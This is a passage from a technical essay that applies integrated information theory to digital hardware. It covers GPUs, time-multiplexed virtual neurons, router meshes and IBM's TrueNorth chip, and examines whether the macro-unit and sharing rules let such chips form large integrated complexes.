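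That leaves the processor core, where many latches change on every tick and results feed back into later steps. We can infer little from the 117-unit model about how large a complex could form there. Tononi and Koch expected only tiny ones, but there seems to be no published calculation for a real core. Any comparison with a neuromorphic chip depends on whether the chip's largest complex exceeds the largest one in an ordinary core, whose size nobody knows.

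### Graphics processors

A graphics processor (GPU), the usual hardware for running large AI models, has thousands of arithmetic circuits working at the same time. It lacks the small computer's single central bottleneck, which might suggest a higher score.

But circuits that work in parallel are not necessarily integrated. Groups of these circuits, called lanes, carry out the same instruction on different numbers. While they do so, one lane's result generally has no effect on its neighbour's, so a cut between the lanes makes no difference, as with the light sensors in a digital camera. At other times the lanes exchange values, mostly through shared memory, where the argument about unread cells applies again. GPUs also switch between many threads (separate streams of instructions) and keep the waiting threads' values in registers. On the checklist, a GPU therefore does better than the 117-unit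 computer on the central bottleneck and about the same on idle storage and taking turns. This is also a derivation, and it does not rule out a moderately large complex somewhere in the control circuits.

The philosopher Derek Shiller (2025) considers how many minds a cluster of GPUs could support if AI systems running on it were conscious. Drawing on debates about personal identity, he finds two coherent answers, that many minds could be interwoven in one cluster or that there could be at most one, but no clear way to decide between them. Under IIT, the number of minds would be the number of complexes in the hardware, regardless of how many models were running. By the 2023 formula, the cluster would probably contain a vast number of tiny complexes, none corresponding to any of the models.

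## Whether a time-multiplexed neuron can count as a unit

A virtual neuron consists of many memory cells plus a circuit that it uses only temporarily. It is much coarser than the chip's finest grain, so it can matter under IIT only as a macro unit. *Intrinsic units* (Marshall, Findlay and colleagues, 2026) sets out the conditions a macro unit must meet. The conclusions about the four-unit core and the 117-unit computer both depended on these conditions once several ticks counted as one update.

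### The conditions

To propose a macro unit, a modeller specifies the smaller units that make it up (its constituents) and the number of micro updates that count as one macro update (its update length). The modeller also specifies a mapping, which turns the sequence of states the constituents pass through during a macro update into a single 0 or 1, and any background units that carry influence for the macro unit. For a virtual neuron, the natural proposal would be its memory cells, and perhaps the update circuit, over one time step, with a mapping that gives 1 if the neuron fired.

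The proposal then has to satisfy four conditions:

1. The macro unit has exactly two states. Telling a third state apart would take machinery inside the unit, and IIT's cuts between macro units cannot reach that machinery to test it.
2. The constituents, assessed as a small system in their own right, have a φs above zero.
3. That φs is higher than the φs of any valid system built from the same constituents and background units, with updates of the same length or shorter. The unit does not have to beat larger systems that contain it, which only a complex must do.
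4. Within one system, no micro unit serves two macro units, whether as a constituent of both, as background for both, or as a constituent of one and background for the other.

The constituents also stay the same throughout an update, although the mapping can depend on different constituents at different moments. IIT requires finding the set of units with the highest φs among all those that satisfy these conditions.

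With *k* constituents and *t* updates, there are 2^(2^(*tk*)) − 2 possible mappings. That is 14 for two constituents and one update, but about 2^65,536 for a neuron whose total takes eight bits, over two ticks. An exhaustive search is infeasible, so any useful verdict on a real core has to come from the conditions themselves.

### Grouping parts that do not interact

Marshall and colleagues illustrate conditions 2 and 3 with four micro units arranged in a square, all off. A unit with no active inputs turns on with probability 0.05. The probability rises by 0.05 if the unit is already on and by 0.6 if its horizontal neighbour is on. Vertical neighbours are not connected at first.

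Under the 2023 formula, each unit alone has a φs of 0.024, which comes from the past because the past gives a lower value than the future. Allowing for the horizontal neighbour's possible earlier states, a unit would now be off with a probability of 0.800 if it was off before and 0.750 if it was on, an average of 0.775. Given that it is off now, the probability that it was off before is 0.800/(0.800 + 0.750), or 0.516. φs is therefore 0.516 × log₂(0.800/0.775), or about 0.024.

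A vertical pair has a φs of zero, because a cut between two unconnected units changes nothing. It therefore cannot be a macro unit, even though an experimenter could easily define it as one and record its state. If a weak connection between the two units raises the probability by 0.01, the pair scores 0.005. That satisfies condition 2 but fails condition 3, because each unit scores higher alone. The pair qualifies only with a stronger connection, which raises the probability by 0.25.

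Memory cells that are holding their contents resemble the unconnected pair. Under the 2023 formula, one perfectly reliable cell scores 1, but two such cells together score log₂(1/1) = 0, because a cut between them leaves the probability of their next state at 1. The pair also scores 0 under the 2026 formula. Under IIT, a number stored in eight cells is therefore eight separate things unless the cells affect one another.

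### Two neurons and one latch

The circuit could do that, since its adder makes each bit of a total depend on the others, but condition 4 limits what can use the circuit. The four-unit core, made up of memory cells A and B, a latch and a turn counter, is small enough to check each option.

To find a macro unit's next state when an update lasts several ticks, the theory lets the constituents of the other units act from their actual states on the first tick. After that, it replaces their states with random ones, so that no unit can pass on another's influence. A background unit, by contrast, keeps receiving signals from the macro unit it is assigned to, but signals from the other macro units become noise.

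Suppose it is A's turn. The latch has to go somewhere:

| Role of the latch | What gets through | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Background for A | A's spikes reach B, but B's do not reach A | A and B together have a φs of 0 |
| Background for B | B's spikes reach A, but A's do not reach B | A and B together have a φs of 0 |
| A separate unit | The latch affects A, but neither A nor the latch affects B | Any system that joins B to another unit has a φs of 0 |
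| Constituent of A's unit | Not applicable | A and the latch have a φs of 0, so they are not a unit |
| Constituent of B's unit | Not applicable | B and the latch have a φs of 0, so they are not a unit |

In the top two rows, influence runs one way, so a cut makes no difference. The third row rules out the two-tick loop in which A affects B, B affects the latch and the latch affects A, because A's influence on B passes through the latch on the second tick, and by then the latch is noise. The bottom two rows fail, as they do at the grain of one tick, because A and B each interact with the latch only on alternate ticks.

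These results are derived from the published rules. The bottom two rows assume constituents that each last one tick. IIT also allows macro units built from intermediate units that each last several ticks, and nobody seems to have searched those, even for a core this small. If such a search succeeded, the latch would still belong to only one of the two neurons.

### 256 neurons and one circuit

The argument for a larger core runs as follows.

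1. Virtual neurons on the same core affect one another only through the shared circuit and the machinery that delivers spikes. No wire joins the memory cells of one neuron to those of another.
2. The bits of a single neuron's total also affect one another only through the circuit, because the adder and the threshold comparison are there.
3. So a neuron's memory cells, without the circuit, have a φs of zero as a group and do not form a macro unit.
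4. Within one system, the circuit can serve at most one macro unit.
5. So at most one of the 256 virtual neurons can be a macro unit in any one system. The other 255 are there only as separate memory cells.

Premises 1 and 2 are facts about the hardware, and the count would be different for a chip with more circuits per core. Premise 3 follows from condition 2, and premise 4 is condition 4. Nobody appears to have published this argument for a neuromorphic chip.

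The conclusion leaves a gap, because a single memory cell is a micro unit and can join a system without meeting any further requirement. Perhaps the circuit could belong to one neuron, and the memory cells of the other 255, without circuits of their own, could be attached to that neuron.

The treatment of long updates closes most of this gap. A bare cell has no background units to carry its influence, so it can affect another unit only through its actual state on the first tick, and the circuit reads only one neuron's cells per tick. The cells of every other neuron have no effect on the rest of the system, so a cut that isolates them makes no difference. A system with a φs above zero could therefore include at most two of the 256 neurons, the owner of the circuit and the neuron whose turn comes next, however long the update is.

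It is doubtful that even the owner counts as a unit. For 255 turns out of 256, its memory cells only hold their values, so at the grain of one tick they drop out of any group that includes the circuit. The circuit alone would then score higher than the circuit plus the neuron, and condition 3 would exclude the neuron.

### Ways around the sharing rule

Under IIT's published definition, two neurons that share a circuit cannot both be units of one system, even if they never use the circuit at the same time. The definition lists a unit's constituents and background without saying when each one belongs to the unit, and the constituents are fixed throughout the update. Two units in one system also cannot have separate time slots, because every unit's update ends at the present when its past is assessed and starts at the present when its future is assessed. Ownership can change from one assessment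 to the next, so the circuit may belong to neuron A on one tick and neuron B on the next, but at neither moment are both of them units of one system.

Lengthening the update does not by itself let a time-multiplexed neuron count as a unit. A whole time step is the most natural grain for a network of virtual neurons, because every neuron has its turn and its spikes can reach others, but the same circuit still serves all of them within that step. Longer updates can work when each macro unit has its own hardware. In another of Marshall and colleagues' examples, eight micro units form two halves, and each half roughly copies the other. When each half is treated as a macro unit over two updates, φs is 1.118, compared with at most 0.135 for any set of the micro units. Each half has four micro units of its own, including the one that sends its output to the other half. A time-multiplexed version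 would use a single set of four units for both halves in turn, and under condition 4 that set could not count as two units.

Treating the whole core as one macro unit avoids any conflict over sharing, since there is only one unit, but conditions 2 and 3 are harder to meet. A core that includes idle memory cells or a free-running counter has a φs of zero at the grain of one tick, so those parts have to be left out. The remaining busy part of the circuit might qualify if its latches affect one another strongly enough, but this is undecided for any real core. Some integration is not enough. In Marshall and colleagues' remaining example, four units have a φs of 0.020 together, but two pairs inside them have 0.044 each, so the four cannot be one unit.

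If part of a core did qualify as a unit, it would have only two states, so the activity of the core's 256 neurons would be reduced to a 0 or a 1. On its own, any two-state unit can score at most 0.427 under the 2026 single-bit formula and 1 under the 2023 formula. It also has at most one distinction, so its Φ would be very small. Many cores, each contributing one such unit, could in principle form a larger system if the connections between them allowed it.

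The last possibility is that each virtual neuron is a separate complex. Condition 4 does not rule this out, because it applies only within a system. According to Marshall and colleagues, two complexes can use the same background units, and one complex can serve as background for another. So 256 complexes could all use one circuit.

If the circuit is in the background, each complex contains only the neuron's memory cells. These do not affect one another over one tick, so each cell is a complex by itself under the 2023 formula, and under the 2026 formula it is either nothing or close to it. Over a longer update, the circuit could carry influence between the bits of one neuron, but the sharing rule would then apply to the bits, and most of the adder and comparator would have to be assigned to one bit at a time. The rules do not exclude a division of the gates that gives several bits together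 a φs above zero, but checking whether one exists would take a gate-level model. If it does, the result would be 256 separate complexes of a few bits each, none of which would contain the network that the chip is running.

### A larger unit that wins only with enough noise

Macro units can have a much higher φs than their parts, and the smallest example in *Intrinsic units* shows why this advantage is sensitive to noise. The example has two units, and each is likely to turn on only if both are on. Otherwise, each turns on with probability 0.05, or 0.06 if it is off and the other is on. Both are currently off. The pair has a φs of 0.005 and each unit alone has 0, so the pair qualifies as a macro unit. The best mapping counts the pair as on only when both units are on.

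The macro unit's φs can be worked out by hand. If the macro unit is off, the pair is in one of three micro states, and the chance that both units turn on is (0.05 × 0.05 + 2 × 0.05 × 0.06)/3, or 0.0028. The macro unit therefore stays off with probability 0.9972. If it is on, it turns off with probability 1 − 0.95², or 0.0975. Given that it is off now, the probability that it was already off is 0.9972/(0.9972 + 0.0975), or 0.911. The past again gives the lower score, 0.911 × log₂(2 × 0.911), or 0.788. This matches the published value and is more than 150 times the pair's score.

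Under the 2026 formula, differentiation for the future is −log₂ 0.9972, or 0.0041, which lowers the macro unit's φs to the same value. The pair's φs stays at 0.005, because differentiation at the micro grain is still high enough not to limit it. The macro unit therefore scores slightly lower than the pair, which is consistent with the threshold of 0.096 for *p* that Mayner and colleagues found.

Grouping tends to remove noise. Under the 2023 formula this was its main benefit, because a more predictable unit specified its past and future more sharply. The new formula limits that benefit, and digital logic has almost no noise to begin with. Changing the formula will not make virtual neurons into units, however, because the sharing rule excludes them before anyone calculates a score.

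### How the rules for grouping changed

IIT's developers first grouped units by averaging. In work with Hoel published in 2013 and 2016, a macro unit's state depended only on how many of its constituents were on. Averaging suits a group of similar neurons but not a stored number, because it treats the bit patterns 1000 and 0001, which stand for eight and one, as the same state.

*Black-boxing and cause-effect power* (Marshall, Albantakis and Tononi, 2018) added a second way of grouping elements, the black box, which takes its state from one output element and hides everything else. One of the paper's examples is a biological neuron, with its synapses and cell body inside the box. In principle, a virtual neuron could also be described this way, with its stored total hidden and its spike as the output.

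The 2018 conditions were looser because they allowed a black box to have more than two states and did not require it to have a φs above zero of its own. Its constituents only had to contribute to its output, and integration was tested for the system as a whole by cutting between micro elements, even inside a box.

The black boxes in one of the 2018 examples appear to fail the 2026 conditions. The example has three XOR gates (an XOR gate outputs 1 when its two inputs differ), each receiving the other two gates' outputs through delay elements that copy a signal. Treating each gate and its two delay elements as one black box over two ticks raised the 2018 measure of Φ from 0.25 to 1.875. Inside each box, the delay elements feed the gate, but the gate sends its output only to other boxes and not back to the delay elements, so the box has a φs of zero. The eight-unit example from 2026 has a weak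 feedback connection inside each half, which closes the loop there.

Most groupings failed even under the looser conditions. In 2018, Marshall and colleagues tried 124,176 ways of forming black boxes in an eight-element model of the fission yeast cell cycle. On average, 278 of them (about 0.2%) had a Φ above zero in a given state of the model.

The 2018 version did not allow an element to be part of two black boxes. It also held elements outside every box fixed in their current state, so a latch left in the background would have carried no spikes. The 2026 framework lets background units change during a long update, so they can now carry influence, and it extends the ban on sharing to cover this role. A circuit that serves hundreds of neurons violates the ban in both versions.

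### Is the sharing rule justified?

The verdict on virtual neurons depends mostly on this rule, so its justification matters. Marshall and colleagues (2026) argue mainly that the same cause-effect power should not be counted twice. If one latch carried the influence of two units, its power would appear in the effects of both, and the system would look more integrated than its hardware is. They compare the rule to "screening off" in other theories of causation, where an intermediate cause blocks credit from passing through it.

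In 2018 they gave a further reason, unrelated to IIT's postulates. It concerns when a physical system implements a computation, a question the philosophers Hilary Putnam and David Chalmers had worked on. If the parts that stand for the computation's elements may overlap, practically any physical system can be said to implement any computation. Requiring separate parts for separate elements prevents this. The requirement also predates the analysis of the 117-unit computer by six years, so nobody can have introduced it to get the right answer there. That defence does not cover the ban on sharing background units, because the first draft of *Intrinsic units* came out in 2024, within months of that analysis, and all four of its authors had also worked on the analysis.

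The double-counting argument is weaker for time-multiplexing than for a circuit that serves two units at once. When the circuit updates A and then B, the updates are separate events with their own inputs and results, so crediting one to A and the other to B does not count anything twice. The argument would support a rule that no micro unit may serve two macro units *on the same tick*, but the published rule is stricter.

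A defender of IIT can reply that a macro update is a single step for the system, with no earlier or later parts. Only an outside observer with a finer clock could tell if the circuit switched from one neuron to another within that step. This fits the exclusion postulate, which requires a unit to have definite borders. But the reply assumes that the borders cannot vary within an update, and Marshall and colleagues state this without arguing for it at length. Someone who accepts all five postulates could still reasonably doubt it.

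Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, raise a broader objection. They agree with IIT that whatever matters for consciousness must belong to the system itself, but argue that tying the units to hardware elements is an outside observer's choice. On their view, a unit could be a combination of elements, such as a weighted mixture of several hardware variables, which might capture the system's own organisation better than a list of its gates. They also leave open that a system could be conscious at more than one grain at once, in which case a simulation could support experience at its coarse grain regardless of what happens at the finer grain.

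IIT lets units be combinations of hardware elements, so the first part of the objection is about overlap. Two different mixtures of the same eight variables share all their constituents, which condition 4 forbids. Kanai and Ma also need a restriction, to avoid the problem that Putnam and Chalmers raised. They require that a system's states be physically supported, respond properly to interventions, and not depend on how anyone labels them. Virtual neurons might well satisfy these conditions, since changing the number stored for neuron A changes the chip's later behaviour just as it would if A were a separate circuit. Kanai and Ma do not claim this for any actual machine, and say only that a stored-program computer "may or may not" meet their requirements.

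Their second point concerns the exclusion postulate, which they do not claim to refute. If exclusion is false, the sharing rule loses much of its support, but so does IIT's method for deciding what is conscious.

Relaxing the rule would not favour neuromorphic chips over conventional computers. The same rule keeps the four data registers of the 117-unit computer from counting as four macro units. If virtual neurons on a neuromorphic core could share a circuit and still count as units, simulated neurons on an ordinary processor might count too, and Findlay and colleagues' conclusion about simulated brains would also be in doubt.

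## Whether spike packets can join the cores into one system

Under the sharing rule, no system can contain more than one or two of a core's 256 virtual neurons. The hardware itself could still form a large complex, because the cores are physical circuits that can influence one another through wires and routers. The units of such a complex would be latches and gates, whatever network the chip was running.

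### How a packet crosses the chip

A chip with 64 cores of 256 neurons each has 16,384 neurons, so a 14-bit address can identify each one. When a neuron fires, its core writes an address into an outgoing buffer, where the router beside the core picks it up. A router is a small switch, typically connected to its own core and to the routers on four sides. It reads the address, works out which connection leads towards the destination, and copies the packet into the next router's buffer. This repeats until a router passes the packet to its own core, which marks an input line as active. If two packets need the same wires at once, one waits.

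If all 256 neurons in one core connected to all 256 in another, giving each connection its own wire would take 65,536 wires. With addressed packets, 14 wires and a few control signals are enough. Each spike crosses between the cores once, and the receiving core looks up the weights in its memory.

Neurons can share wires like this because they fire slowly compared with the speed of the links. Suppose a link passes one packet every 10 nanoseconds and each neuron fires ten times a second. Even if every spike on the chip crossed the same link, only about 164 packets would cross in a one-millisecond time step. The link could carry 100,000, so it would be idle more than 99% of the time.

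### The weakest cut

φs is what a system loses at its weakest cut, the one with the smallest loss per connection it could sever. In the version that Marshall, Grasso and colleagues (2022), in *System Integrated Information*, set out, a cut can sever each part's inputs from the rest, its outputs to the rest, or both.

Spikes that travel only one way between two cores don't join them into one system, because the theory cuts connections one direction at a time. If core 1 sends spikes to core 2 and core 2 sends none back, cutting core 2's outputs to core 1 changes nothing, so φs is zero. Cutting both directions at once would make the pair look integrated, because losing core 1's spikes would change what core 2 does next.

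Weak connections lower φs without making it zero. In one of the paper's examples, four noisy units have evenly spread connections, and φs is 48.1% of the information the system specifies about itself. The figure is 21.2% when the units form two tightly connected pairs with weak connections between them, and 10.0% when three units are tightly connected and the fourth is loosely attached.

The calculation for two cores joined by one link can be done by hand. Each core has four one-bit units, and each unit takes the XOR of the other three, so it turns on if an odd number of them are on. One unit in each core is a port, which also reads the other core's port. The table compares one core with the pair, first under the 2023 formula for perfect hardware, then under the 2026 formula for units that each make an error once in a million updates.

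| System | φs, 2023 formula, no errors | φs, 2026 formula, rare errors |
|---|---|---|
| One core | 4 | 0.0000058 |
| Both cores, link in one direction only | 0 | 0 |
| Both cores, link in both directions | 1 | 0.0000115 |

Random noise on any actual input to an XOR unit makes its output equally likely to be 0 or 1, so a cut loses one bit for each unit it disturbs. The weakest cut is the one that loses the least relative to the number of connections it could sever. Within a single core, several cuts tie for weakest, and the published rule for ties picks the one with the greatest total loss. That cut disturbs all four units, so φs is 4. For the pair, the weakest cut severs every input to one port and separates the rest of that port's core from the other core. It could sever 31 connections but disturbs only the port, so φs is 1. Each core has a higher φs than the pair, so under the 2023 formula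 the chip has two complexes.

The 2026 formula gives the opposite result. On nearly perfect hardware, intrinsic differentiation limits φs, and differentiation grows with the number of units. The pair of cores has eight units and a single core has four, so the pair's φs is twice as high, even though the link is just as narrow as before. Both values are tiny, but a complex only needs a higher φs than the sets that overlap it, so the two cores become one complex. This follows from the formulas of Mayner and colleagues, who do not discuss such a case.

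Narrow links are therefore much weaker evidence against a large complex than they first appear. Under the 2026 formula, a digital chip stays divided only where integrated information across a cut is exactly zero, as it is across the one-way link.

### What an idle router contributes

Packet networks have many such cuts. Each buffer in a router has a flag that is 1 when the buffer holds a packet. While the flag is 0, the next router ignores the buffer's address bits, so they affect nothing, and any larger set that includes them has a φs of zero. The same is true of a packet that is waiting while the router forwards another.

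The flag itself matters even when it is 0, because a 1 would put a packet into the next buffer. Under IIT, what a unit could do matters as well as what it is doing. In their 2025 proposal, Marshall and colleagues likewise say that silent neurons in the brain contribute to consciousness as long as they could fire. An idle mesh might therefore still be integrated through its flags.

In an idle mesh, though, one flag influences another only in the direction packets travel. Many networks also use a routing rule that prevents closed loops, for example by sending every packet along its row first and then along its column. Without such a rule, each buffer in a ring of full buffers could be waiting for the next to empty, and the network would lock up. With it, the flags of an idle mesh form no loop, so no set of two or more of them has a φs above zero.

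A full buffer stops the buffer behind it from sending packets, so influence can run backwards through a congested mesh. Such a mesh could therefore contain small integrated regions that an idle one lacks, though engineers size networks to avoid congestion.

Any larger loop has to pass through the cores. A core that stores arriving spikes until the next time step breaks the loop, because a newly stored spike has no effect until the core reads it. The loop closes over a whole time step, but then the routers have to act as background units, and each can carry influence for only one macro unit in the system. These conclusions come from applying IIT's rules to a generic design, and real chips differ in how they store spikes and handle jams.

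### The argument from few inputs

Tononi and Koch had a simpler reason to expect digital hardware to break up into separate systems, that each logic gate has few wires going in and out. A gate usually has a handful of inputs, while a cortical neuron has thousands. If this argument worked, it would show that any chip made of ordinary gates breaks up, however its cores communicate.

A standard circuit called a ring counter is a counterexample to this reasoning as it stands. It is a closed loop of bits in which each bit copies the one before it, so a single 1 travels around the loop. Engineers can use one to step through turns. Under the 2023 formula, a ring of four or more bits has a φs of 2 whatever its length, and no smaller part of it scores above zero. A core that used a 256-bit ring as its turn counter would therefore contain a 256-bit complex that has nothing to do with its neurons.

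Although gates with one input each can form a large complex, its Φ would be modest. Each bit forms a distinction by itself, no group of bits forms a further one, and each bit's causes and effects overlap with those of only a few others. Φ therefore grows roughly in proportion to the complex's length.

Units with only three inputs each can form a single complex with a large Φ. In *Existence of an infinite family of substrates satisfying all the postulates*, Mayeux (2026) studied a ring in which each unit takes the XOR of itself and its next two neighbours. If the ring has at least eight units and the number is not divisible by three, it is a complex in every state, because the whole ring scores above 4 and every smaller part scores below 4. With all units on, Φ is more than 26 million for 20 units and more than 10⁴⁶ for 40. The proof checker Lean verified both theorems against the definitions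 of IIT 4.0.

The proof assumes that nothing exists outside the ring, so a ring inside a chip would also have to score higher than larger sets that include its surroundings. It also uses the 2023 formula and assumes perfectly reliable units. Under the 2026 formula, such a ring scores zero, like any deterministic system. But by the same reasoning as for the two cores, any tiny error rate gives the whole ring more differentiation than its parts, so it is a complex again.

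These rings differ from the rest of a digital chip because all their connections matter at every update. An XOR gate's output changes when any one input changes, whatever the values of the others. A multiplexer's output doesn't depend on the inputs it has not selected, and a memory cell's data inputs have no effect until a signal triggers it to store. Most of a neuromorphic core, like most of a conventional processor, consists of selectors and storage. Tononi and Koch may well be right that such machines break up into many small systems, but the number of wires per gate is not the reason.

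### Do neuromorphic chips lack bottlenecks?

Marshall and colleagues state in their 2025 proposal that neuromorphic architectures lack bottlenecks. For a packet-routed digital chip, this is true only of the chip as a whole. No single processor or memory handles everything, many cores work at once, and packets can take many paths across the mesh. The chip therefore differs from the small stored-program computer that the same researchers analysed, whose entire simulation passed through one multiplexer.

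Each core has its own bottlenecks. All influence among its neurons passes through its update circuit, and everything it sends to other cores passes through one port. Replacing one central bottleneck with many local ones lets more happen at once, but it does not put A's neuron in direct causal contact with B's. At any moment, nearly all of the simulated connections are inactive entries in memory.

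The claim fits a chip with a separate circuit for each neuron and a separate wire for each connection. On such a chip, all 65,536 connections between two groups of 256 neurons could act at once, and a cut between the groups would disturb every neuron in both. Analog chips may not meet this condition either, because where their digital spikes share wires, the routers and the sharing rule matter again. An experiment on BrainScaleS would therefore be more a test of parallel neurons than of a network without bottlenecks.

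The answer depends largely on what Marshall and colleagues include in their model. If the model has a direct wire between each pair of connected neurons, it leaves out the packet routing, which is the part of Loihi, SpiNNaker and TrueNorth that most needs analysing.

### Aaronson's grid and Tononi's reply

The concern so far has been that a packet network scores too low, but it might also score very high for reasons unrelated to the neurons it serves.

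In *Why I Am Not An Integrated Information Theorist* (2014), Aaronson described a system that only multiplies a list of numbers by a fixed matrix, chosen so that every large group of outputs depends heavily on every large group of inputs. DVD players use similar arithmetic to correct errors. Under the version of Φ that Aaronson used, a slightly adjusted form of this system integrates half the information it contains. With a long enough list, its Φ would exceed any plausible value for a human brain.

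Aaronson anticipated the reply that a physical machine has few wires per gate. With only about three wires per gate, XOR gates can form an expander graph, a sparse network in which any group of gates connects to a larger group of neighbours, and this network would still integrate a great deal of information. Aaronson took this as a refutation of integrated information theory, because a theory of consciousness should at least imply that people are conscious and error-correcting circuits are not.

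According to Aaronson's *Giulio Tononi and Me*, Tononi accepted the conclusion and replied that even an expander is unnecessary, and that a large square grid of XOR gates would be conscious. Aaronson estimated the Φ of a grid of *n* gates at about √*n*, or roughly 1,000 for a million gates, while the Φ of a single line of gates stays at a small constant.

Tononi offered several arguments for accepting this. Intuition has been wrong before, as when people thought the Sun went round the Earth. IIT also explains why losing the cerebellum, which has more neurons than the cortex, hardly affects consciousness. Seeing a blank wall is also a rich experience, made up of countless places with positions and distances between them. Tononi argued that something physical must specify those relations, and that a grid does so through its own causal structure.

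Aaronson replied that Tononi was relying on the common-sense judgement that the cerebellum is not conscious, while forbidding the same kind of judgement about the grid. This seems right as far as it goes, because the cerebellum can support IIT only if we already know something about which systems are conscious. Most people are at least as sure that the grid is not conscious. A defender of IIT can say that the cerebellum evidence is about our own consciousness, which patients can report on, but then it tells us little about whether anything else is conscious.

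Aaronson also asked why a rope should not count if a wall does, since a rope's points have an order and distances too. Mayeux's ring, a one-dimensional line closed into a loop, makes this question harder to answer. It has an enormous Φ under the 2023 definitions. In the sizes Mayeux checked exhaustively, up to 13 units, its distinctions were exactly the unbroken stretches of three or more neighbours, plus the whole ring. That is close to the kind of spatial structure Tononi attributed to the grid.

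IIT's developers still hold that grids can have high Φ. In *Upper bounds for integrated information* (2023), Zaeemzadeh and Tononi showed that the upper bound on Φ grows faster than exponentially with the number of units. They conjecture that densely connected lattices, like those at the back of the cerebral cortex, reach "hyper-astronomical" values. They add in the same passage that systems with fault lines, certainly including computers, break into many small complexes.

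### Could a router mesh be such a grid?

The routers of a neuromorphic chip are commonly laid out as a grid, each connected to its neighbours. If only this layout mattered, the grid might be the largest complex on the chip. Someone who accepts Tononi's reply could not dismiss that result as absurd.

A router mesh resembles Tononi's grid of XOR gates mostly in its layout. Each gate in the grid responds to its neighbours at every update, while a router responds to a neighbour only when a packet from it is waiting and gets its turn. An idle mesh can also be cut in ways that make no difference, which is not true of the XOR grid. Under the theory's published rules, a router mesh in ordinary use should therefore score far below an XOR grid of the same size, and it probably contains no complex larger than a few units. This result is derived for a simple router, and a gate-level model could reveal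 loops in the control circuits that the derivation misses.

If the mesh contained a large complex, its structure would reflect the chip's layout. Loading a different network changes the addresses in memory and the traffic, but each router still has the same neighbours. Strongly connected simulated neurons might be at opposite corners of the chip, and unconnected ones might share a router. This would be one of the three outcomes that Marshall and colleagues list for their planned experiment, a rich structure unrelated to the simulated system. The chip might then be conscious to some degree under IIT, but not in the way a brain with the same network would be.

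The same result would apply to ordinary processors. Large server processors also link their cores with a mesh of routers, and their links are usually wider than a spike packet needs because they carry whole blocks of memory. Under the 2023 formula, wider links help integrate the mesh, so a conventional multi-core chip could be more integrated than a neuromorphic one.

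## TrueNorth: fixed circuits, 256 neurons to each

TrueNorth is close to the generic design in the earlier sections, so the arguments about shared circuits and packet networks can now use real figures. Merolla, Arthur, Alvarez-Icaza and colleagues presented the chip in *Science* in 2014 as a "non-von Neumann" architecture, meaning it is not a conventional computer. It has 5.4 billion transistors and 4,096 cores. According to EDACafe (2019), which quotes the *Science* paper, each core has 256 input lines, 256 neurons and a 256-by-256 grid of programmable connections between them. In total, the chip has about a million neurons and 256 million connections. A global clock marks time steps of one millisecond.

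Published descriptions differ on how many neuron circuits a core has. *Memory and information processing in neuromorphic systems* (2015) gives 256. *Low-Power Neuromorphic Hardware for Signal Processing Applications* (2019) describes a single circuit time-multiplexed over up to 256 neurons.

TrueNorth's transistor count is evidence that 256 neurons share each circuit. IBM's neuron model takes 1,272 logic gates, according to *Cognitive computing building block* (2013). Giving each of the million neurons its own circuit would take about 1.3 billion gates, or 5.3 billion transistors at four per gate, which is nearly the whole chip. The main memory needs roughly another 2.6 billion, at the usual six transistors per bit, so separate circuits would not fit.

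### One time step in one core

Valancius, Richter and colleagues (2020), in *FPGA Based Emulation Environment for Neuromorphic Architectures*, rebuilt the TrueNorth core on a reprogrammable chip and described its parts. Together with the University of Utah's *Spiking Networks Architecture*, a set of lecture slides, their account gives this sequence:

1. The clock ticks, and the core looks up which input lines have a spike due. A small memory called the scheduler holds this record, with a row for each line and a column for each of 16 time steps.
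2. A controller reads the first neuron's 410-bit word from the main memory. The word contains 256 connection bits (one per input line), four weights, the leak, the threshold, the running total and an address for outgoing spikes.
3. The controller goes through the 256 lines in turn. If a line has a spike due and its connection bit is 1, the neuron circuit adds one of the four weights to the total. Each line has a fixed type, which determines which of the four it uses.
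4. The circuit applies the leak and compares the total with the threshold.
5. If the neuron fires, the core sends a packet with four numbers in it: how many cores to travel horizontally, how many vertically, which input line to activate, and in which time step.
6. The core writes the new total back to memory, and the controller moves on to the next neuron. After the 256th, the core idles until the next tick.

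One pass therefore takes 65,536 checks of a line against a connection bit. On the chip, the connections are bits in memory that the controller uses one at a time, although diagrams of TrueNorth usually show them as a grid of crossing wires.

Some things do happen in parallel. The core reads all 410 bits of a memory word at once, and the router and scheduler can handle packets while the neuron circuit is busy. Above all, the 4,096 cores work at the same time.

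### Physical units

The main memory of one core holds 256 words of 410 bits, 104,960 bits in total, and the scheduler holds another 4,096 bits. The remaining units are the latches and gates of the neuron circuit, the controller and the router.

As the network runs, it rewrites only the running total in each word of memory. The connections, weights, thresholds and addresses, which make up more than nine-tenths of the word, stay as the user loaded them because TrueNorth has no on-chip learning. These bits affect the totals but nothing on the chip affects them, so, like the turn counter in the four-unit core, they cannot belong to a complex with anything else at any grain. A conventional computer does slightly better on this point because its processor can write to its memory.

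Choosing the grain is harder. Only the neuron circuit runs on a clock, and it works only when the controller sends it instructions. The controller, scheduler and router are clockless, so below one millisecond TrueNorth's "next state" is ill-defined, as it is for clockless chips generally.

At one millisecond the problem disappears, because every core has finished its pass before the next tick. A simulator can even compute the next state exactly. Preissl, Wong and colleagues (2012) described it in *Compass*, and IBM designed it alongside the chip to be equivalent to it. The *Science* paper, as quoted in Portside's *IBM Researchers Make A Chip Full of Artificial Neurons*, reported that networks on the chip "match spike-for-spike with Compass". In its largest run, on a Blue Gene/Q supercomputer, Compass simulated 65 billion neurons of the TrueNorth design, 388 times slower than real time.

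So the chip and a conventional supercomputer running Compass have the same TPM at the level of virtual neurons when they run the same network. Under IIT, that TPM is not enough to assess either machine, because the virtual neurons must first qualify as macro units. If it were enough, both machines would get the same result.

### The shared circuit and the core as a single unit

TrueNorth's virtual neurons do not qualify. All 256 neurons in a core depend on one circuit, so by the sharing rule no system can contain more than one or two neurons from the same core.

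That leaves the core, or some busy part of it, as a possible unit. One candidate is the register in the neuron circuit that holds the running total as the weights are added. This register has a φs of zero, because an adder passes carries only from lower bits to higher ones. During an addition, the higher bits never affect the lower ones, so a cut from higher to lower bits changes nothing.

When the neuron fires, the reset lets every bit affect every other. However, the step before is an addition, and the next neuron's total soon overwrites the register. Since φs takes the weaker of past and future, the reset does not raise it. These results assume updates of one clock tick and a plain adder.

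The control circuits are a better candidate. In IBM's design, the controller has 269 states, 256 of which check one input line each. If each state has its own latch, the controller is a long loop of latches that become active one at a time, like the ring counter described earlier. By the 2023 formula, it might be the largest complex in the core, with a φs of about 2 and a modest Φ. Its structure would be the same whichever network the chip was running. The scheduler also has a loop of 16 control blocks that pass a token along, but the token moves only once per time step, and each block holds its value between moves.

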